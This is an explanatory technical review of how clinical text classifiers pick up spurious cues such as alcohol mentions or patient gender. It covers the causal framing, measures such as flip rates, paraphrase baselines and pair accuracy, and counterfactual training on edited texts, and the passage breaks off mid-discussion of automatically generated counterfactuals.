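# Counterfactual training data and causal prompting against spurious correlations in clinical text classification

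## Surface cues in clinical text and the two defences

Clinical text classification automatically assigns medical or psychological writing, such as a discharge summary or a post on a support forum, a label from a fixed list, such as "current drug use" or "depression". Hospitals and researchers want these labels because clinicians record much information in free text that never reaches the structured fields of the record. However, a classifier can reach the right label for a poor reason. It may infer drug use from a mention of alcohol because the two often appeared together in its training texts. One remedy is to train the model on texts edited to break this association. Another is to instruct the model in the prompt to separate the evidence for a label from details that merely accompany it.

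Fine-tuning, one of two common ways to build such a classifier, takes a language model already trained on a large body of text and continues the training on labelled notes. In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether patients would go home the day after spinal surgery, using notes written on the day of surgery from 1,956 stays. They took BioClinicalBERT, a model already trained on clinical text, and cut each note to at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). They then adjusted a small set of added weights to reduce a penalty that grows as the model's probability for the true outcome shrinks. This procedure doesn't restrict which words the model may use. Their first version relied heavily on tokens such as "discharge" and "dc", which appeared where a surgeon had already written down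 the plan.

In prompting, the user gives the model an instruction and a clinical note without changing the model's weights. In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had large language models first find the words in a note that refer to drug use, then answer a multiple-choice question about the patient's drug status with the options current, past, and none or unknown. Researchers call prompting zero-shot when the prompt contains only instructions and the note, and in-context learning when it also contains a few solved examples (Sakib and colleagues used three). A prompted model has seen no labelled notes beyond those examples, but it still has associations learned from its original training text, which nobody has checked for correlations between cues and conditions.

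Three collections of hospital text recur in the experiments. MIMIC-III holds the de-identified records, including free-text notes, of 38,597 adults treated in intensive care at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012 (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*). The Social History Annotation Corpus (SHAC) contains note sections on drinking, smoking, drugs, work and housing. Medical students marked the status of each substance as none, current or past, using a scheme from *Annotating Social Determinants of Health Using Active Learning* (Lybarger, Ostendorf and Yetisgen, 2020). The released version has 4,405 sections, 1,877 from MIMIC-III and 2,528 from the University of Washington. The i2b2 obesity set, from a 2008 competition, consists of 1,237 discharge summaries from the hospital group Partners HealthCare. According to *A comparative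 study on deep learning models for text classification*, three experts judged the summaries for 16 conditions, including obesity.

### Spurious correlation as a graph

A spurious correlation is an association between a feature of the text and the label that holds in the training data but can change elsewhere, because the feature is not evidence for the label. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) describes it more briefly as "useful in the training data but unreliable in general". The feature, called the cue, may be a gender word, a mention of alcohol or a clinician's habits of phrasing.

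Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) point out in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* that supervised models use whatever information a feature carries about the label, and that standard statistical theory does not distinguish good associations from bad ones. They use causality to make the distinction, calling an association spurious when it comes from something such as a common cause rather than from a causal path between the feature and the label.

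Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, draw the clinical case as a graph with four nodes. Y is the label, for instance the diagnosis. X is the text of the note. C is the cue, here the caregiver who wrote the note and therefore its writing style. X* is the part of the text that carries the evidence about Y and is unaffected by C. Nobody observes X* separately, so it has to be recovered from X.

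Y → X* → X ← C, with a further link C ⋯ Y

The arrows run from cause to effect. The patient's condition shapes the evidence, and the evidence and the caregiver's style together produce the words on the page. The dotted link has a different standing. It covers whatever makes certain caregivers see certain conditions, and a new rota or a new hospital can undo it. In probabilities, the graph amounts to

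P(X, X*, C, Y) = P(Y) · P(X* | Y) · P(X | X*, C) · P(C | Y).

Feder and colleagues hold the first three factors fixed and let the last, P(C | Y), vary freely between hospitals. They show that the best classifier using X* alone is equally accurate in all of these hospitals, and that no other classifier has higher worst-case accuracy across them. The problem is difficult because a classifier that also uses C can be more accurate in the hospital that supplied the training data.

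The dotted link can arise in two ways, which Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call confounding and selection. Confounding is a link through a common cause. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, give the example of a classifier trained on records from several hospitals that differ both in how often they see a condition and in how their staff write. Boilerplate at the top of a note then predicts the diagnosis, though within any one hospital it predicts nothing. Images have the same problem. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *Data and its (dis)contents*, cite models that detected pneumonia from hospital-specific marks on chest X-rays. For a real example in text, Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*,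 found documented drug abuse in 41.1% of the Washington notes in SHAC and 19.8% of the MIMIC-III notes. They attribute the gap to sampling rather than to the patients. A model trained on the pooled notes can improve its predictions by using any phrase that identifies the hospital.

Selection means that whether a text enters the dataset depends on both the cue and the label. SHAC also has some selection. Its makers picked 71% of the training notes with a procedure that favoured varied and informative cases, and Lybarger, Yetisgen and Uzuner (2023), in *The 2022 n2c2/UW Shared Task on Extracting Social Determinants of Health*, report that this raised the share of patients who use several substances. That was sensible if the aim was to have enough drug users to learn from, but it probably also made alcohol and drug use more strongly correlated in the training notes than in the hospital's notes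 overall.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 notes, of which 200 describe drug users. Alcohol comes up in 160 of those 200 notes and in 240 of the other 800.

| | Alcohol mentioned | Alcohol not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug users | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Others | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| All notes | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The probability of drug use is 40% (160 of 400) in notes that mention alcohol and 6.7% (40 of 600) in notes that don't. A model trained on these notes can therefore use the mention to help predict drug use.

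Suppose the model is then used at a second clinic, where drug use is just as common but staff record alcohol for every patient. Because every note now mentions alcohol, the mention no longer helps predict drug use, and the probability of drug use given a mention is the base rate, 20%. A model that still gave 40% would predict 400 drug users among 1,000 patients when there are 200.

Real classifiers use more than one cue, and a misleading cue causes errors mainly on unclear notes. In the first hospital, alcohol is mentioned in 80% of drug users' notes and 30% of the others, so a mention multiplies the odds of drug use by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. This assumes that the mention is independent of the other evidence within each group. Suppose the real evidence in a note is an ambiguous phrase about "past issues" that puts the chance of drug use at 30%. The mention of alcohol raises it to 53%, so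 a classifier with a threshold of 50% labels the note "drug use". In the first hospital, that label is right 53% of the time. In the second, where the mention should not change the odds, the chance is still 30% and the label is wrong 70% of the time.

The same arithmetic explains why accuracy on data from the same hospital cannot reveal the problem. Developers usually test a classifier on notes held out at random from the collection they trained it on. Those notes have the same P(C | Y), so using the cue improves accuracy in the test just as it did in training. If the developers choose the more accurate of two models, they will tend to choose the one that uses the cue. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) describes such signals as highly predictive within a dataset but clinically meaningless or unstable after deployment.

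Testing on notes from a second hospital helps, but a lower score there does not settle whether a model relies on surface cues. The best system in the 2022 SHAC competition, trained on MIMIC-III notes, had an F1 score (which combines missed and false findings) of 0.901 on further MIMIC-III notes and 0.774 on Washington notes. However, the dataset's makers had picked most of the Washington notes for variety and informativeness, so some of the fall may have nothing to do with cues.

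### Cues that are weak evidence

Unlike the cues discussed so far, some cues are useful evidence. Whether an association counts as spurious depends on what the label means. Veitch and colleagues call this a "problem-specific judgement", which analysts have to make for each use.

Some cues are never evidence for the label, such as the layout of a hospital's template, which has no bearing on whether a patient has diabetes. The classifier should give the same answer whatever the layout. A mention of alcohol is also not evidence if the label means "this note documents drug use", because a line about beer does not document cocaine use. But if the label means "this patient uses drugs", drinkers may well use drugs more often than abstainers, which would make the mention weak evidence.

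A patient's sex is the usual example of weak evidence. Gout is more common in men and gallstones in women. Suppose, with invented figures again, that the odds of some disease are twice as high for men, and that a vague note gives a woman a 30% probability of having it. The same note about a man should give him about 46%. If the note instead contains a plain diagnosis that gives the woman 99%, the man's probability should be 99.5%. Sex should therefore affect the prediction when the text leaves the diagnosis uncertain, and barely change it when the text settles the diagnosis. A classifier that ignored sex entirely would lose a little accuracy on vague notes, but it would be plainly wrong for a classifier to change its answer on a patient with documented diabetes and several insulin prescriptions because "he" had become "she".

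Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, treat gender as irrelevant to all 16 conditions in the i2b2 set because, they argue, the clinical evidence alone determines the correct answer. That is surely right where a summary names the disease, but less certain for some of the labels. *Clinical text classification with rule-based features and knowledge-guided convolutional neural networks* describes the competition's two tasks. The textual task concerned explicit evidence of a disease, and the intuitive task concerned disease status where the text did not mention the evidence explicitly. An expert who has to infer gout from a medication list could legitimately give a little weight to the patient's sex. An answer that changes with the patient's gender is therefore weaker evidence of error when the note is vague than when it is clear.

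Negation words need separate treatment because some writers also call them spurious. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, sort features by two quantities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text that lacks it and has a different label would produce the label in question. They define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency.

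Replacing "denies" with "uses" in "denies cocaine" flips the label, so "denies" is highly necessary. But it is far from sufficient, as "denies alcohol, uses cocaine daily" shows. Their definition therefore counts "denies" as spurious, along with the director's name in a film review, even though a reader needs "denies" and can ignore the director's name. Under the narrower definition given earlier, "denies" is part of the evidence, X*, rather than a cue, so teaching a model to disregard it would do harm.

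### The two defences

The first defence changes the training data using counterfactual texts, which are versions of a text with one thing changed and everything else kept the same. A label-changing edit alters the real evidence so that the opposite label becomes correct. For example, an invented note that reads "Two beers a night, denies drug use" could become "Two beers a night, uses cocaine weekly." Kaushik and colleagues paid people to revise film reviews and sentence pairs in this way, changing only what was needed for a different label to apply. A label-preserving edit alters only the cue, so the same note could become "Does not drink, denies drug use." Feder and colleagues alter writing style, using a language model to produce the note that another caregiver would have written about the same patient.

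Both kinds of edit act on the dotted link in the graph. The first makes every cue appear equally often with either label, and the second makes every patient appear with every version of the cue. P(C | Y) is then the same for both labels, so C doesn't help the model predict Y. The edits have to be good, however, and Sakib and colleagues (2026) object that hospitals rarely have what is needed to make them, because data agreements restrict use of the records, counterfactual texts need expert annotators, and developers seldom know in advance which features influence a model.

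The second defence, causal prompting, uses instructions to get the model to distinguish evidence from cues, without changing the training data or the weights. One form is chain-of-thought, a prompt that asks the model to write out its reasoning before the answer. In the 2025 study of drug status, Sakib and colleagues used five steps: read the note carefully, identify the relevant information, consider the examples, explain the reasoning, and answer. None of the steps mentions alcohol or any other cue. Their more specific warning prompt told the model never to assume that one behaviour implies another, to extract only what the note states explicitly, and to answer "none" where the note does not mention drugs. A third form asks the model a what-if question, such as whether its answer would change if the line about beer were missing. These prompts take little effort and need no edited notes.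 But the association between alcohol and drugs remains in the weights, so prompting helps only to the extent that the instruction stops that association from affecting the answer.

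## Testing whether a classifier relies on a cue

The most direct test changes the cue in a text, leaves everything else alone and runs the classifier again. To find out whether a predicted diagnosis depends on the patient's sex, a researcher can swap "he" and "she", "male" and "female" throughout a set of notes and count how many predictions change. That share is the flip rate:

flip rate = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ŷ(xᵢ′) ≠ ŷ(xᵢ)]

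Here N is the number of notes, xᵢ is a note, xᵢ′ is the same note after the edit and ŷ is the predicted label. The term 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The test doesn't use the correct labels, so it works on unannotated notes. The edit must not change the correct label, which rules out swapping the sex of a patient with ovarian cancer.

A flip rate misses any change that stays on one side of the decision threshold. If an edit lowers the probability of "drug use" from 95% to 85%, the label stays the same and the flip rate records nothing, though an equal push on a less clear note could have changed the answer. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) does register such shifts. With P as the model's probabilities before the edit, Q as those after it, and k running over the labels,

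KL(P‖Q) = Σₖ P(k) log [P(k)/Q(k)].

It is zero when nothing changes and about 0.05 in the example, using natural logarithms. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is the average of the KL divergences of P and Q from their midpoint, so swapping P and Q doesn't change it.

None of these measures has a direction. Ten flips in 100 notes could be five towards "drug use" and five away from it, or all ten towards it, and only the second pattern looks like a bias. To measure direction, a researcher can code each edit as d = +1 (say, man to woman) or d = −1 (woman to man) and fit

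Δᵢ = β·dᵢ + εᵢ,

where Δᵢ is the change in the model's score for one label and εᵢ is noise. The coefficient β then estimates how far the edit pushes the score, and which way.

### Why a flip rate needs a baseline

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that the share of answers that change after a gender swap can't show whether a model relies on gender unless we also know how often its answers change after an edit that should not matter. They used 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice medical questions, leaving out those in which the patient's gender was clinically relevant. Swapping the gender words changed the answer of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on 14.9% of the questions. When another model instead reworded one randomly chosen sentence in each question, altering about the same share of tokens, the answer changed on 14.1%.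 The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

Their explanation is that no edit changes only the patient's gender. It also changes the words on the page, and language models are sensitive to wording in general. The quantity of interest is therefore

excess flip rate = flip rate after cue edits − flip rate after paraphrases.

On the same questions, a 70-billion-parameter model changed its answer less often, after 7.4% of gender swaps and 6.0% of paraphrases, but the gap between the two rates was larger (p = 0.04). Of the two models, only this one showed a detectable gender effect, and it was small.

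The paraphrase used as a baseline has to change about as much text as the edit it is compared with. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of tokens changed by paraphrasing from 5% to 60%, the flip rate on one triage question rose from 6% to 14%. Comparing a one-word swap with a rewritten paragraph would therefore make the swap look harmless. Rerunning the model on the unchanged prompt is too lenient a baseline because it measures only sampling randomness. In their reanalysis of the MedPerturb dataset, 14 of 24 comparisons exceeded sampling noise, but only 2 of those 14 also exceeded the paraphrase baseline.

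MedPerturb had reported that gender and writing style influence language models more than they influence human experts. The reanalysis covered 100 patient descriptions and three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient can manage at home, whether they need a visit, and whether they need resources such as lab tests. The edits swapped gender words, removed them, added hedges such as "maybe", or added colourful language such as exclamations and "really". Combining these questions and edits with two Llama models and five measures gave 120 tests. Only five were significant, all for colourful language on the smaller model, and none involved gender.

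That count slightly overstates the case. Three of the five measures, accounting for 72 of the 120 tests, use only the final yes or no (the flip rate and two measures of agreement between the answers before and after). Yang and colleagues found in their own simulations that these measures rarely detect moderate effects. With 100 descriptions and a strict correction for multiple testing, the tests could easily have missed a modest gender effect. The paraphrases may also have sometimes changed the clinical meaning, which would make a gender effect even harder to detect. Yang and colleagues accept most of this and interpret their null results as "indistinguishable from paraphrasing" rather than as proof of no effect.

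The method can detect large effects. After a gender swap, the answer to "Is this patient male?" changed in 87% of cases for the smaller Llama model and 96% for the larger. The method also detected a small effect outside medicine. When Qwen3-32B had to decide whether a short biography described a professor or a nurse, changing the person to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. The model's scores were usually far from the threshold, so the excess flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points, and a team that looked only at flips might have missed the bias.

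*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), a study of diagnosis over several turns, also finds that adding text with no new diagnostic information can change a model's answers. It compared cases that repeated earlier evidence with cases that included irrelevant text, and the model's next response differed in 5.5% to 34.4% of the comparisons.

Even if gender swaps flip predictions only about as often as paraphrases do, the flips are still unacceptable, because a patient's diagnosis shouldn't change with a pronoun. But the paraphrase baseline matters for choosing a remedy. If a model is unstable under any rewording, training it on gender-swapped notes targets the wrong problem.

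### Deleting the cue and rescoring

Some cues have no natural opposite to swap in. A line about beer is one, and the obvious test is to delete it. *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?* (2026) gives a simple formula for this. For a patient's account X, a clause s and the correct disease y*,

ΔP(s) = P(y* | X) − P(y* | X without s).

A large positive value means the model's confidence depended on the clause. The paper counts a decision flip when the diagnosis after the deletion is not y*, which makes sense only if the model was right before the deletion. It also recommends checking where the lost probability goes. If the model is using the symptoms sensibly, the probability should move to a disease that shares the remaining symptoms.

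Deletion has two weaknesses. Removing "no chest pain" makes the finding unknown rather than stating that the patient has chest pain. If a note contains two versions of the same cue, deleting either one may not change the prediction because the other is still there.

Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, deal with both. They split each case into separate findings, show the model many different subsets T of them, and record the margin of a diagnosis d over its closest rival:

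v(T) = score of d given T − highest score of any other diagnosis given T.

For two findings a and b, the interaction is v(a,b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(none). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the margin is −1 with neither finding and +1 with either or both. Deleting either finding alone from the full case changes nothing, but deleting both lowers the margin by 2. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + (−1) = −2, which shows that the findings are redundant.

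They ran five open-weight models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 structured cases from the DDXPlus dataset, then asked five medically trained reviewers to judge 130 of the strongest effects. The reviewers did not know which model an effect came from or how the software had classified it. They judged 111 valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. All 11 invalid effects were among 20 that the software had flagged because a negative finding seemed to raise support for a diagnosis. In several, "no recent travel" raised the model's support for asthma or Guillain-Barré syndrome. The other 9 flagged effects were clinically reasonable, so the flag alone was right only about half the time.

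Testing one finding at a time would have found none of the 11 invalid effects, and testing pairs would have found 4. This comparison favours the larger search, because the reviewers' sample came from a search that went up to three findings. When the researchers marked hidden findings as "not specified" instead of removing them, suspicious effects fell from 1.38 to 0.15 per case in the model BioMistral, but only from 2.38 to 2.17 in Qwen. Most of BioMistral's suspicious effects were apparently reactions to missing text.

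Liao and colleagues then removed suspicious findings from chosen cases to see whether the diagnosis depended on them. In a case of inguinal hernia, details about a rash had interacted strongly with abdominal pain, which makes no clinical sense. Removing them left hernia's rank among the diagnoses unchanged and raised its margin by 2.25, so the diagnosis did not depend on the rash even though the model had misused it. In a case of myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, the text explicitly mentioned a family history of the disease. Removing that phrase cut the margin by 9.50 in Qwen, which kept the diagnosis, and by 6.13 in BioMistral, which changed it. Family history is legitimate evidence here, so the objection is to how much weight the models gave it.

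A larger check used 86 records that the model had diagnosed correctly. Removing or replacing the skin findings in the suspicious hernia cases strongly changed the scores 29.3% of the time, but changed the rank of the correct diagnosis only 4.6% of the time. In cases where skin findings were clinically plausible evidence, the figures were 45.0% and 12.5%. Sensitivity to a finding is therefore a poor sign of error unless someone has first decided what the finding means for that diagnosis.

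### Comparing error rates and hospitals

Another test needs no edited texts, only labelled ones. It takes the notes whose correct label is negative and compares how often the classifier wrongly calls them positive with and without the cue. With y = 1 for drug use and C = 1 for a mention of alcohol,

false-positive gap = P(ŷ = 1 | y = 0, C = 1) − P(ŷ = 1 | y = 0, C = 0).

In the invented hospital of the previous section, 240 notes about people who did not use drugs mentioned alcohol and 560 did not. If a classifier wrongly labelled 36 of the 240 and 28 of the 560 as drug use, the gap would be 15% − 5% = 10 percentage points. This calculation must leave out the real drug users because drug use was more common in the notes that mentioned alcohol, so even a perfect classifier would show a gap across all the notes.

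Sakib and colleagues (2025) found false positives of this kind for mentions of alcohol and of smoking. A gap in error rates alone doesn't prove that the mention caused the errors, because notes about drinkers may also be longer or contain more vague phrases about "past issues", and these differences could mislead the classifier. Deleting the mention from the same notes and measuring the error rate again would help separate these explanations.

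Testing on another hospital's data measures the combined effect of everything that differs there:

transfer drop = score at the first hospital − score at the second.

*Why Do Self-Harm Prediction Models Struggle to Generalise?* (2026) reports that a model for detecting self-harm in emergency triage notes had an AUPRC of 0.85 at the Royal Melbourne Hospital and 0.78 at a regional hospital in the same Australian state. The model used gradient-boosted decision trees rather than a language model. AUPRC summarises how well a model finds true cases without false alarms, and it tends to fall when true cases are rarer, so a drop can reflect a different mix of patients as well as different wording. The mix of departments can matter too. *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (2026) suggests that a drop in performance on notes from another institution had more to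 do with clinical specialty than with the institution, since the model misclassified text from psychiatric evaluations.

A score that does not drop at the second hospital is also inconclusive, because both hospitals may have the same misleading correlation. The test is more useful for estimating how well a classifier will perform at a new site.

### Failing to react to decisive evidence

A classifier that gives every patient the same answer has a flip rate and a false-positive gap of zero. In Yang and colleagues' reanalysis, the smaller Llama model answered yes to the question about resources for 99 of the 100 patients. Swapping their gender produced no excess flips, but that is very weak evidence about whether the model would use gender in a closer decision.

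So there are two opposite ways to fail: reacting to what is irrelevant, and not reacting to what is decisive. Detecting the second takes pairs of cases linked by a label-changing edit. With M pairs, and aⱼ and bⱼ as the two cases in pair j,

pair accuracy = (1/M) Σⱼ 1[ŷ(aⱼ) = y(aⱼ)] · 1[ŷ(bⱼ) = y(bⱼ)].

A model that never changes its answer gets at most one case in each pair right, so it scores zero.

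In *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) built such pairs from published prescribing rules. One rule calls for a lower dose of the painkiller tramadol in older adults whose creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 30 mL per minute. The rule doesn't apply to a patient whose clearance is 52, so a model that still picks tramadol as needing a lower dose has learned the warning without its condition. Experts checked every question, and each model received the two questions in a pair separately.

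Across 28 models, mean pair accuracy on 89 linked pairs was 20.0%. The best model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, reached 48.3%. Every model was also less accurate on single questions when the patient's details were changed, with average accuracy falling from 63.6% with fixed details to 45.1% with changed ones. Models were better at adding a warning when a rule began to apply (57.7%) than at withdrawing it when the rule stopped applying (37.1%). In 85.6% of the failures to withdraw a warning, the model's written rationale mentioned the changed detail.

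The open-weight medical models solved an average of 13.8% of the pairs, compared with 19.2% for open-weight general models and 31.8% for proprietary ones. This gap does not show that medical training does harm, because seven of the 12 medical models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, while most of the general ones were larger. In the closest like-for-like comparison, MedGemma-27B, a medical adaptation of Gemma-3-27B, solved 23.6% of the pairs and the original solved 5.6%. But MedGemma was much worse at withdrawing warnings (32.4%) than at adding them (76.1%).

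*MedEinst* (2026) uses pairs of diagnostic cases that differ in the decisive evidence, and sorts the failures of three reasoning models by type. Sometimes the model omits the decisive finding, and sometimes it mentions the finding but chooses the most likely disease without testing that diagnosis against it. More advanced models also invent a mechanism that makes the contradictory finding fit the wrong diagnosis. GPT-5, itself one of the three models, sorted the failures, and human experts checked a subset.

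Real notes are harder to edit in this way, because few single changes settle the answer. Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025), in *DeVisE*, ask for less: when a patient's vital signs get worse, the predicted risk should go up. They took 1,001 intensive-care notes from MIMIC-IV, a successor to MIMIC-III, and changed one thing at a time, such as the heart rate, age, gender or ethnicity. Eight models then predicted whether the patient would die in hospital and how long they would stay in intensive care. For vital signs, the researchers used a severity scale s from −2 (very low) through 0 (normal) to +2 (very high), and counted a response as correct when

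sign(prediction after − prediction before) = sign(|s after| − |s before|).

They repeated everything with short templates that listed only the demographic details and vital signs. The results for vital signs below are averages over the eight models.

| Task and input | Labels that flipped | Responses in the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, full notes | 4.4% | 67.1% |
| Death in hospital, templates | 21.9% | 87.9% |
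| Length of stay, full notes | 3.4% | 65.2% |
| Length of stay, templates | 29.0% | 81.0% |

The models reacted much less to a changed vital sign when it appeared in a full note. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the other information dilutes its effect. Some of this weaker reaction may be reasonable, since a note that describes a stable patient still does so after the heart rate is raised in one line. Some of the edited values were also extreme, with the "very low" range for heart rate running from 1 to 40 beats per minute.

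The flip rates are hard to interpret without the models' accuracy. On the templates, GPT-OSS-120B changed its prediction about death after only 1.6% of the edits and was 93% accurate. Predicting survival for everybody would also have been 93% accurate, because 7% of the patients died, so these figures don't show that the model is steady or capable. For length of stay, the models chose among four equally common categories and averaged 29% accuracy on full notes and 26% on templates. Guessing would get 25%, so a change in one of these predictions isn't much evidence about medical reasoning.

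Edits to gender and ethnicity had smaller average effects than edits to age, but flipped up to 23% of the labels in some comparisons. The main results don't compare that figure with a paraphrase baseline, so Yang and colleagues' objection could apply to it. Where the differences were significant, most models predicted longer stays for Black patients and shorter ones for white, Asian and female patients. This pattern is more informative than the flip rate because general sensitivity to wording would not obviously produce it.

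### Searching for unknown cues

Every test so far starts with a suspected cue. Developers often don't have one, so *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, writing each as a line of code that returns true or false for a given text. For MNLI, a dataset in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the model proposed 625 patterns. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172.

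The software then looked for patterns associated with a label in one part of the training data and checked that the association held in another part. It kept the ten highest-scoring patterns, including words shared by the two sentences (associated with "follows") and negation words in the second (associated with "contradicts").

An association in the data doesn't show that a classifier uses it, so two further steps test the classifier itself. The first is a version of the false-positive gap. Among texts where the pattern points to the wrong label, it checks whether the classifier predicts that label more often than it does where the pattern is absent. In the second, GPT-4o edits the pattern out while keeping the correct label, code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks the meaning. The measure is the average change in the probability of the associated label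 k:

Δp = mean of [p(k | edited text) − p(k | original text)].

A classifier counts as using a pattern if removing the pattern clearly and significantly lowers this probability. In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label.

The classifier BERT used nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining, used six. Removing the overlap in words lowered the probability of "follows" by up to 15 percentage points. Neither model used the pattern with the strongest association in the data ("always" or "every" in the first sentence, "never" or "no" in the second), by this test. Finding a suspicious correlation in a hospital's notes would therefore not be enough to show that a classifier relies on it.

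Ravuru and Srivastava tested the method on inference, online toxicity and film-review sentiment, but not on clinical notes. For toxicity, the pattern with the largest effect was insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them lowered the predicted probability of "toxic" by about 66 points, but insults are surely part of what makes a comment toxic. The software can show that a classifier uses a pattern, but not whether the pattern is a spurious cue or real evidence, and in clinical notes it could well flag "denies".

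The other limitation is that every pattern has to fit in a line of code. Code can find a hospital's boilerplate heading because the wording is fixed. But Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their method cannot detect biases of style or topic, and a caregiver's writing style is the cue that Feder and colleagues put in their graph.

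## Training on edited texts whose label changes

With label-changing edits, a model trains on both the original text and a minimally edited version that has the opposite label, as in this invented pair for "current drug use":

- "Drinks at weekends, smokes heroin daily." (drug use)
- "Drinks at weekends, has never tried heroin." (no drug use)

"Drinks at weekends" and "heroin" each appear once with each label, so neither can help the model tell the two sentences apart. The model has to use "smokes" and "daily" in one sentence or "has never tried" in the other.

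The same thing happens across a whole collection. In the invented hospital described earlier, 400 of the 1,000 notes mention alcohol, most of them about people who don't use drugs. Suppose editors wrote an opposite version of every note and left any mention of alcohol unchanged. Each label would then have 400 notes that mention alcohol and 600 that don't, so the probability of drug use would be 50% with or without the mention. The edits would also raise the share of drug users in the training data from 20% to 50%. A model trained on this data would overestimate drug use among the hospital's patients unless its developers corrected for the change.

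### Edited film reviews

The best-known test of the method is a 2019 experiment on film reviews by Kaushik and colleagues. They hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to reverse the sentiment of 2,500 reviews. One worker, for example, changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". The researchers inspected the edits and rejected about 2%. They trained several classifiers on 1,707 original reviews, with and without the edited versions. The table gives the accuracy of BERT and of a support vector machine (SVM), a simpler classifier that adds up a weight for each word.

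| Training data | SVM, original reviews | SVM, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 originals and their edits | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The SVM trained on 1,700 originals did no better than guessing on the edited reviews, and doubling the number of originals barely helped. It had learned to associate "horror" with bad reviews and "romantic" with good ones. The editors had no reason to change such words, so the words no longer predicted the label in the combined data.

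This comparison favours the classifiers trained on edits, because the edited test reviews were produced in the same way as the edited training reviews. Texts from other sources are a fairer test. Compared with training on an equal number of ordinary film reviews, training on the edits raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Across five classifiers and these three sources, training on the edits gave lower accuracy in only one of 15 comparisons, by 0.7 points.

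For the simpler classifiers, the edits also had to make up a large share of the training data. When Kaushik and colleagues added the same 1,707 edits to 19,000 originals, the SVM got 76.2% of the edited reviews right, down from 87.3% with fewer originals.

They also edited sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset for the same inference task as MNLI. Here, training on edited pairs more clearly lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs. BERT trained on 8,300 pairs, most of them edited, scored 73.5% on ordinary pairs and 64.6% on pairs whose first sentence had been rewritten. BERT trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs scored 77.8% and 44.6%, respectively.

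### Why the edits work

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, tried to explain these gains with a small causal model. A hidden common cause z influences both the evidence x₁ and a cue x₂, but only the evidence affects the label y:

x₁ = bz + noise,  x₂ = cz + noise,  y = ax₁ + noise.

A linear regression that sees x₁ exactly gives the cue no weight. If it sees x₁ with some error, the cue becomes useful, because it carries information about z and therefore about the true value of x₁. Let s be the variance of that error, and set a, b, c and all the other variances to 1. The paper's formulas then reduce to

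weight on the evidence = 3/(3 + 2s),  weight on the cue = s/(3 + 2s).

The weights on the evidence and the cue are 1 and 0 with no error, and 0.6 and 0.2 with s = 1. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on limited data similarly measures the evidence imperfectly and so relies on cues. A label-changing edit sets the evidence by hand, which breaks its link to the cue z, so z no longer predicts the label.

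If this is right, the words that editors changed should matter more on new kinds of text than the words they left alone. The researchers tested this by replacing one group or the other in the training reviews with random words. Replacing the edited words lowered an SVM's score by about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 on Yelp. Replacing the unedited words lowered it by about 10 points on film reviews but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp. On Yelp, BERT's score fell by 31.4 points without the edited words but also by 13.6 without the unedited ones, so the unedited words were still of some use to BERT.

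The same paper compared human edits with rewrites by four automatic systems designed to reverse a text's sentiment. On Amazon reviews, BERT scored 83.3% after training with human edits and 80.0% with the same number of unedited reviews. With the automatic rewrites, it scored between 61.8% and 78.4%, which was worse than with unedited reviews.

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, tried a simpler automatic method. They trained a classifier and listed the words it gave large weights. For each word, they looked for two nearly identical reviews with opposite labels, one containing that word and the other a different listed word in its place, such as "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book". If the match was close enough, they treated the word as real evidence for the label, replaced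 it throughout with a dictionary antonym and reversed the labels.

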